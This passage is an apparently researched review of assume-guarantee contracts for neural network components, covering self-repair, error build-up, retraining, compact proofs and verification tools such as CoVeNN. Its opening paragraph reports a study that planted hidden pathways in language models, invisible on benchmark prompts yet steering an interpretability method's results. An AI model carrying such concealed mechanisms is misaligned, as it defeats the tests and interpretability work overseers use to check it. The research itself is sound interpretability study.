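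*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and influences behaviour when researchers intervene. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before and no test on those prompts would have revealed the change. Liu then used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of a model's internal state to replace to change its answer in a chosen way. On a task about gender, with one kind of planted pathway in the model, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways.

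The best reply is to prove the guarantee for a whole range of inputs instead of testing it on texts. A proof for all x from 0 to 3 covers x = 0 even if no text ever produces it. But a wide range includes many combinations of values that never occur, and the guarantee has to hold for those too, so it is weaker or harder to prove. The alternative is to assume a narrow range and make no claims about ablated or edited models.

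An input outside the assumption doesn't always cause trouble. *Addressing divergent representations* also describes cases in which unnatural internal states are harmless.

### What the assumption has to cover

In the example, head 2 reads x directly, but in a real transformer it would read x after normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) that each component affects almost every later one through the normalisation divisor. A contract for head 2 might therefore seem to need an assumption about every earlier component.

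The contract only needs an assumption about the divisor. Suppose normalisation can make x appear up to 10% larger or smaller than it is. Head 2 then adds between 0.7 × (3 − 1.1x) and 0.7 × (3 − 0.9x), so the sum lies between 2.1 and 3.21, which is almost as good as the original range of 2.1 to 3.

In real networks, normalisation can weaken the guarantees much more than this. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) calculates how far a transformer's input can change without changing the prediction. The guaranteed distance was much greater when the model's normalisation didn't divide by the standard deviation, and accuracy was about the same.

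Researchers can also remove the division from a model after training. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant in one normalisation step at a time, training the model a little more after each replacement. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On text without unfamiliar tokens, the modified models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. Estimates of heads' direct effects that held the divisor fixed were off by about 49% on average in the original GPT-2 small, but exact in the modified version. However, the largest modified model failed badly on a few unusual passages, and a contract for a modified model doesn't automatically apply to the original.

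The residual stream raises a broader problem because a transformer component can read anything that earlier components have written to it. A well-designed software module receives only the inputs its interface lists, but a complete list of what a transformer component depends on could include most of the network.

However, the contract doesn't have to list the earlier components, because they can affect a later one only through the streams it reads. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the whole residual vector as a possible bottleneck through which all information from earlier layers has to pass. An assumption about this vector covers every earlier component. But the vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, and Mueller notes that such large units are hard to interpret.

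Developers could instead train models whose components take fewer inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss. This doesn't directly help with existing models, although the paper also describes sparse models trained alongside ordinary ones, with linear maps that translate between the two.

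A head that does several jobs needs a contract with several cases. The line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would need one case for newlines, one for long words and one for years. A proof about dates would use only the case for years, so a long contract doesn't necessarily make every proof long. Missing cases are a bigger problem. Part of the successor head's benefit came from texts that fitted none of its known jobs, so its contract would need a fallback for them, such as a limit on the size of the head's output.

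Smaller components don't always have fewer roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that even a single weight can be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each. The researchers could explain many individual weights in sparse models, but they say this isn't true of ordinary models.

The hardest case is a component that responds to a signal nobody has identified. The backup heads in GPT-2 small respond to the name movers' output, but mostly not to the part that raises the logit of "Mary", and researchers don't know what the rest represents. A contract could still refer to the signal without naming it, because the head's query weights determine which directions in the residual stream affect its attention. The contract's assumption could limit the stream's values along those directions, and the name movers' contracts would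 then have to guarantee those limits. Without knowing what the values mean, researchers would find it difficult to judge which texts these contracts cover. Until someone identifies the signal, a contract for a backup head will probably be either very long or too weak to be useful.

### Errors that build up

Descriptions of real components are rarely exact, and small errors in each could make a long chain of them unreliable. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) bound the combined error in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. If the description of each component is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, the combined description of the first i components can be wrong on up to i × ε of them. With an error of 1% per component, this bound reaches 100% at 100 components and so guarantees nothing. If the errors are independent, the combined description is still right on about 37% of inputs.

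Strict contracts allow no exceptions, but they have a similar problem, because small uncertainties in the guarantees can add up to wide ranges.

In practice, errors can also shrink. Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be true, and described its computation in three steps. To see how errors spread, they replaced each clause in the output of the described first step with a random one 1% of the time.

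| Step | Error of this step's description alone | Error of the description up to this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.2% |

An error of 1% per clause becomes almost 10% per formula because each formula has ten clauses. Adding the errors of the three steps gives a worst case of 28%, but the full description was wrong on only 3.2% of formulas. The last step combines many signals, so a mistake in one of them often doesn't change the result. Palumbo and colleagues conclude that researchers should test all the steps together as well as separately.

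Compensation can also reduce errors. In the two-head example, an error of 1 in x changes the sum by only 0.3, because head 2 offsets the rest. Relays, which reinforce earlier signals, would make the error larger.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) identifies accumulating errors with no recognisable structure as a key obstacle to short proofs about a model. It suggests proving guarantees for typical cases instead of the worst case, which would be easier, but such guarantees are weaker than a contract.

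### Retraining

The argument that a component's function is fixed applies only while its weights are frozen. Further training can change the functions of all components at once and can also change the role of a component that stays the same.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced some of the attention heads in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters with short programs, then retrained the model to restore its performance. Performance recovered, but the model bypassed the programs. When Somani changed the training so that the replaced heads had to matter individually, the computation moved to a later head.

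Contracts can't prevent this, but they show what to check afterwards. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses the standard notion of refinement, in which one contract refines another if it holds under at least the same conditions and guarantees at least as much. A retrained component that satisfies a refinement of its old contract also satisfies the old contract, so proofs that relied on the old contract remain valid.

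For instance, the two-head proof needs only the weaker guarantee that head 2 adds at least 0.7 × (3 − x). If retraining changes the factor from 0.7 to 0.8, head 2 still satisfies this guarantee, and the proof remains valid. This saves less work when training has changed every component, because someone then has to check each one against its contract again.

### Three uses of a contract

Self-repair is a much bigger problem for some uses of a contract than for others. Someone might use a contract to prove what the intact model does, predict what a modified model will do, or decide which component is responsible for an answer. The researchers discussed here don't separate these uses.

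Self-repair doesn't in principle prevent us from proving what the intact model does, because nothing has been removed and any coupling between components is part of the functions that the contracts describe. But it can hide mistakes in the contracts. Palumbo and colleagues describe a network in which two parallel components perform the same computation, and the description of each is wrong. If researchers replace one component with its description, the other still supplies the right information, and the final answer doesn't change. A wrong description can therefore pass a test that checks only the final answer. Comparing the description with the component's own output would reveal the mistake.

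Predicting the behavior of a modified model is harder. If x is 3 and someone removes head 1, treating each head's contribution as fixed gives a predicted fall of 3 in the sum. The sum actually falls by 0.9, from 3 to 2.1, as the conditional contract predicts. With self-repair, contracts therefore give false predictions if they leave out the coupling between components, and no prediction if the modification takes a component's input outside what its contract assumes. Modifying a component can also invalidate its own contract. If someone ablates head 2, it no longer follows its formula and the sum is x, which can be 0. These problems matter because developers prune, compress and edit models.

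Self-repair causes the most trouble for assigning responsibility. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after an ablation. Mueller compares backup heads to a case that philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but her throw still caused the break.

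The two heads are in the same position when x is 3. Head 1 supplies all 3 logits, but the model would still give the right answer without it. The contracts show that head 1 adds 3 and that removing it lowers the total by 0.9, but not which number measures its responsibility.

*The Hydra Effect* suggests turning to the theory of actual causality, which tries to define what caused a particular event. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) both use Joseph Halpern's definition, under which we can hold some other variables at their actual values when testing whether one thing caused another. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. Similarly, if head 2 keeps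 adding 0, removing head 1 lowers the sum from 3 to 0 and the model gives the wrong answer, so head 1 is a cause of the right answer.

Researchers measure a direct effect in much the same way, by holding all other components at their original outputs. This suggests that a direct effect is sometimes a better guide to responsibility than a total effect. But the direct effect gives an odd result when one component erases another's output. Suppose an early component adds 5 logits and a later one cancels them. Removing the early component while holding the later one at −5 lowers the score from 0 to −5, so the early component appears responsible for 5 logits that never reached the output.

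Mueller gives a similar warning about chains of causes. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked, but they don't survive because of the boulder. Likewise, contracts can be chained from one component to the next, but the first component isn't always responsible for what the last one does.

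## Proofs about networks built from proofs about their parts

A few research groups have proved or tested claims about a whole network by working on its parts. These networks range from thousands to tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP, no normalisation and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of sequences.

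The researchers worked out how the models do this and used the explanation to prove how accurate the models are. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 30 and 31, the 31 gets about 77% of their combined attention.

There are only about 17 million possible sequences, so running a model on all of them is one way to prove its accuracy. But each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. A shorter proof treats the model as three parts: where the head attends, what it copies, and a direct path from the last number to the output. For models with this structure, it is enough to check simpler sequences that keep the original's largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from it. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³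 instead of 64⁴.

Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the three parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the pattern in the attention | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume the worst about anything they don't calculate. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal" ablation, which gives the unexplained parts of the model whatever values do the most harm.

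A proof that assumes the worst about each part separately can give a much weaker bound than the true one. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, y and −y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is z, so it never falls below −0.1. But the lowest value of the first term is 0 and that of the second is −10.1, so a proof that treats them separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least −10.1. The same problem arises from giving each head its own fixed range when one head compensates for another.

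The fix is to move the part of the second term that depends on y into the first term before finding the lowest values. The terms become 0 and z, and the guarantee improves to −0.1. In the transformers, this rearrangement raised the accuracy guaranteed by the shortest proof in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Building a proof about a network from proofs about its parts only works if someone knows how the parts are related. In one attention head, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and the product has one simple pattern that is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with this pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix separately also causes only small errors, but nobody has a short explanation of how those errors combine. Assuming that they combine in the worst possible way gave a limit on the total error that was orders of magnitude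 larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise, and it would be a serious problem for longer chains of contracts. Suppose 100 components each add an error of either +0.1 or −0.1. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be about 1 in magnitude, but a proof that can't rule out all the errors having the same sign has to allow for 10. They suspect that when such errors don't build up, there is often no short explanation of why.

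A better explanation of the model helps to tighten the guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. The method also works for longer sequences. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the three-part proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% and took less than two minutes. Checking every sequence instead would take about a billion trillion times as much computation as training GPT-3.

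### Splitting an image network into stages

Proofs about larger networks usually concern robustness. For example, a classifier is robust around a photograph if changing every pixel by up to some small amount never changes the label. Programs called verifiers can prove this by calculating the range of values each neuron could take. But they have to keep track of the entire network, which takes a lot of memory. Duong and colleagues tried two leading verifiers, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Both could handle image classifiers with nine blocks of layers, but ran out of memory at twelve.

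Their tool, CoVeNN, cuts a network into two or three consecutive subnetworks and runs an existing verifier on each. It looks for cuts that fall between layers, cross few neurons and come late in the network, and it makes each subnetwork as large as the verifier can handle. The composition rule for contracts then combines the results.

The difficulty is finding a range for the values at the cut that works for both subnetworks. For one neuron in the paper's worked example, the search goes as follows:

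1. The verifier calculates a rough range that certainly contains the neuron's value, −5 to 5. This is too wide to prove the property for the second subnetwork.
2. CoVeNN searches for inputs that make the value as low or as high as possible, and finds values from −2 to 2. Inputs it hasn't tried might still go beyond this.
3. It guesses a range between the two, −3 to 3.
4. The verifier tries to prove the guess for the first subnetwork and fails. However, it does prove that the value never goes more than 1 beyond the guess, so −4 to 4 is a proven range.
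5. The verifier checks the second subnetwork again, assuming −4 to 4. This time the proof succeeds, so the property holds for the whole network.

CoVeNN does this for many neurons at once and concentrates on those with the widest ranges. It stops after four rounds or an hour. A successful search is a full proof of the property, because each subnetwork relies only on ranges that the verifier has proved for the one before it. If the search fails, the property may still be true.

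Duong and colleagues tested 20 robustness properties on each of seven networks. Four were image classifiers, and three were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The table compares CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, which did better than αβ-CROWN on the whole networks:

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Proved on the whole network | Proved with CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 10,000 | 3 | 20 |
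| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 0 | 5 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 230,000 | 0 | 9 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 348,000 | 0 | 18 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 706,000 | 0 | 13 |

CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT alone. Splitting the networks and using only the rough ranges was enough to prove 45, and refining the ranges added the other 50. With αβ-CROWN as the underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved 59. No tool in the study could prove or disprove 42 of the properties.

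These are real assume-guarantee proofs, but their contracts specify ranges of values rather than roles such as "this head copies names". A typical contract is "if every pixel stays within these limits, this neuron's value stays between −4 and 4", which doesn't describe what the neuron detects or what the subnetwork is for. Each contract also applies to only one image, and CoVeNN has to find new ranges for the next one. So the method never produces a fixed specification of a subnetwork that engineers could reuse.

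Ranges can also hide compensation, depending on where the network is cut. In the earlier example with two heads, a cut between the heads leaves head 2's response inside the second subnetwork, so a verifier that tracks this response can still prove that the sum is at least 2.1. But if the cut comes after both heads, while their outputs are still separate numbers, the contract contains only one range for each output, and the proof fails.

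### Descriptions that are right on most inputs

Palumbo and colleagues work with descriptions of what each part does, and allow these to be wrong on a small share of inputs. They divide a network into consecutive steps and describe each one with a short program that works on symbols instead of vectors. One translator reads symbols from the network's vectors, and another turns symbols back into vectors. The description then has to meet four conditions, which they call axioms, on nearly all inputs:

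| | One step alone | All steps up to this one |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal state** | Given the network's actual input to the step, the description produces the same symbols as the network | Given only the original input, the description arrives at the same symbols as the network |
| **Final answer** | Replacing the step with its description doesn't change the answer | Replacing this step and all earlier ones doesn't change the answer |

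They estimate the error from a sample of test inputs and report an upper limit on it with 95% confidence. This takes much less work than a proof, but the limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

The main example is the small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. It has two layers and about 400,000 parameters. The first layer groups the symbols of the formula into clauses. The second tests different assignments of true or false to the variables. Of the 512 neurons in its MLP, 34 matter for the answer, and each of these becomes active when certain assignments make the formula true. If any of them is active enough, the model outputs that the formula can be true.

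Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other uses small decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Changes the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 30.9% of formulas | 0.3% of formulas |
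| Decision trees | 18.2% of formulas | 1.3% of formulas |

The lists describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the model's answers better, so a researcher who checked only the final answers would choose the less accurate description.

Replacing a step with its description can also change what later steps do, even if the description is correct. The description of the first layer gave the right clauses for every test formula, but replacing the layer with it changed up to 4.2% of the final answers. The translator writes a standard vector for each clause and average values everywhere else, so it leaves out other information that the second layer uses.

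The 34 neurons had a similar problem. The description records only whether a neuron is active, meaning its activation is above 0.5, but the last step adds up the neurons' outputs, so it depends on how active they are. When the researchers translated "active" back into a value of 0.5, the model's answer changed on 13.5% of formulas with the lists and 24.9% with the decision trees, so they had to use a value of 2 instead.

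Self-repair could make such omissions harder to notice. Suppose someone described a name mover in GPT-2 small as "copies Mary" and replaced its output with a vector that only raises the logit of "Mary". The backup heads respond mostly to other parts of the name mover's output, which this vector would lack. They might react as if the name mover were missing and start copying "Mary" too. The model would still answer "Mary", so comparing final answers wouldn't reveal that the description had left out a signal.

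A parallel part can hide a wrong description of another part, so Palumbo and colleagues sketch a stronger condition that covers every combination of parts replaced by their descriptions. Nobody can check this condition efficiently because there are too many combinations, which is also why nobody can test every possible set of ablations.

The result also depends on when two internal states count as the same. The researchers tested an existing explanation of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. When they treated states as the same if they had the same effect on later steps, the explanation was wrong on at most 0.03% of inputs. When they instead compared the second step's values rounded to one decimal place, the explanation failed on almost every input. Judging states by their later effects is reasonable for the intact model, but it could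 miss differences that matter only after an ablation.

### Finding parts worth specifying

These methods require someone to choose the parts first, and layers and heads may not be the best choices. Lee and colleagues instead divide a classifier by class. They make a copy of the classifier for every class, remove half of its units, and leave the remaining weights unchanged. Each copy gives a score for its own class, and the highest score decides the answer. The division counts as successful if it meets three conditions:

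- The combined copies disagree with the original on at most 10% of inputs near a decision boundary. In practice, these are the 20% of inputs where the original's top two scores are closest.
- For any two copies, the units they share make up at most half of all the units that either one uses.
- Every copy is at least 30% smaller than the original.

The second condition excludes the trivial solution of repeating one smaller network for every class. One standard method for shrinking networks essentially did this. The copies it produced together disagreed with the original on only 1% of these inputs, but some of them were 99% identical.

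Lee and colleagues tested two text tasks with a small version of BERT, a transformer that processes text but doesn't generate it. On a task with 14 topics, the copies gave different answers from the original on 5.2% of the inputs near a boundary and met all three conditions. On a news task with four topics, they gave different answers on 21.3% and failed. Two image classifiers, one of them a transformer, also failed. The paper's general conclusion that language transformers can be divided this way rests on one success in two text tasks.

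The successful division doesn't give us good contracts for the individual copies either. On the 14-topic task, the best copy disagreed with the original on 1.7% of the inputs near a boundary, and the worst on 50.7%. The combined answer was still good because the other copies' scores could outweigh the errors. The paper suggests that smaller networks like these would make verification easier, but leaves testing this to future work.

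Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues offer a more general way to choose the parts in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). They require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the part's function to within a set error. The explanation "it computes some function" is true of every part but too vague to meet this requirement. Among the explanations that meet it, they prefer the shortest.

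The length is the combined length of two descriptions, one of the parts and how they connect, and one of how the parts relate to concepts that people understand. Dividing a network differently, without changing what it computes, is an improvement if it shortens the first description by more than it lengthens the second.

Suppose describing a head with three jobs takes 900 bits. If it is split into three heads, the description might take 200 bits per head and 100 for the connections, or 700 in total. The split saves 200 bits, so it is worthwhile unless the new heads are more than 200 bits harder to interpret. This comparison could help with the line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, since researchers have proposed a split but need a way to tell whether it is good.

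However, the second cost depends on who is reading the explanation, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues rely partly on the conjecture that people can understand most of the important things an intelligent system does. They make this assumption explicit by giving shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure they expect people to find easy, but that doesn't show that people do find them easy.

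Their framework makes clear that researchers have to choose which inputs to use when they measure an explanation's error. If they include the inputs that ablations produce, a backup head's explanation has to cover what the head does when the name movers are missing.

### The distance from current language models

None of these five works tests self-repair or a polysemantic attention head. The transformers that find the largest number couldn't show self-repair between components, because each has a single head with no MLP or normalisation after it. CoVeNN's networks have no attention heads. The closest case is the formula-checking transformer, where several of the 34 neurons respond to more than one assignment and more than one neuron can recognise the same formula. But the researchers didn't ablate some of the neurons to see whether others made up for them.

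The networks in these proofs are also much smaller than language models. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, roughly 175 times as many as the largest network on which CoVeNN proved anything. Llama-3.1-8B has about 11,000 times as many as that network, and about a million times as many as the transformers that find the largest number.

Even with more computing power, it would still be unclear what a proof about an entire language model should establish. For most of what the model writes, nobody has defined a correct output as precisely as we can define the largest of four numbers or an unchanged label. A narrow task, such as choosing between "Mary" and "John", would be a more realistic target.

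Gross and colleagues planned to extend their method to one-layer transformers with an MLP, and left open whether it can work for large models. They think this depends mainly on whether researchers can explain large models accurately enough, since the parts of their proofs they couldn't shorten seemed to cover the parts of the model they didn't understand.
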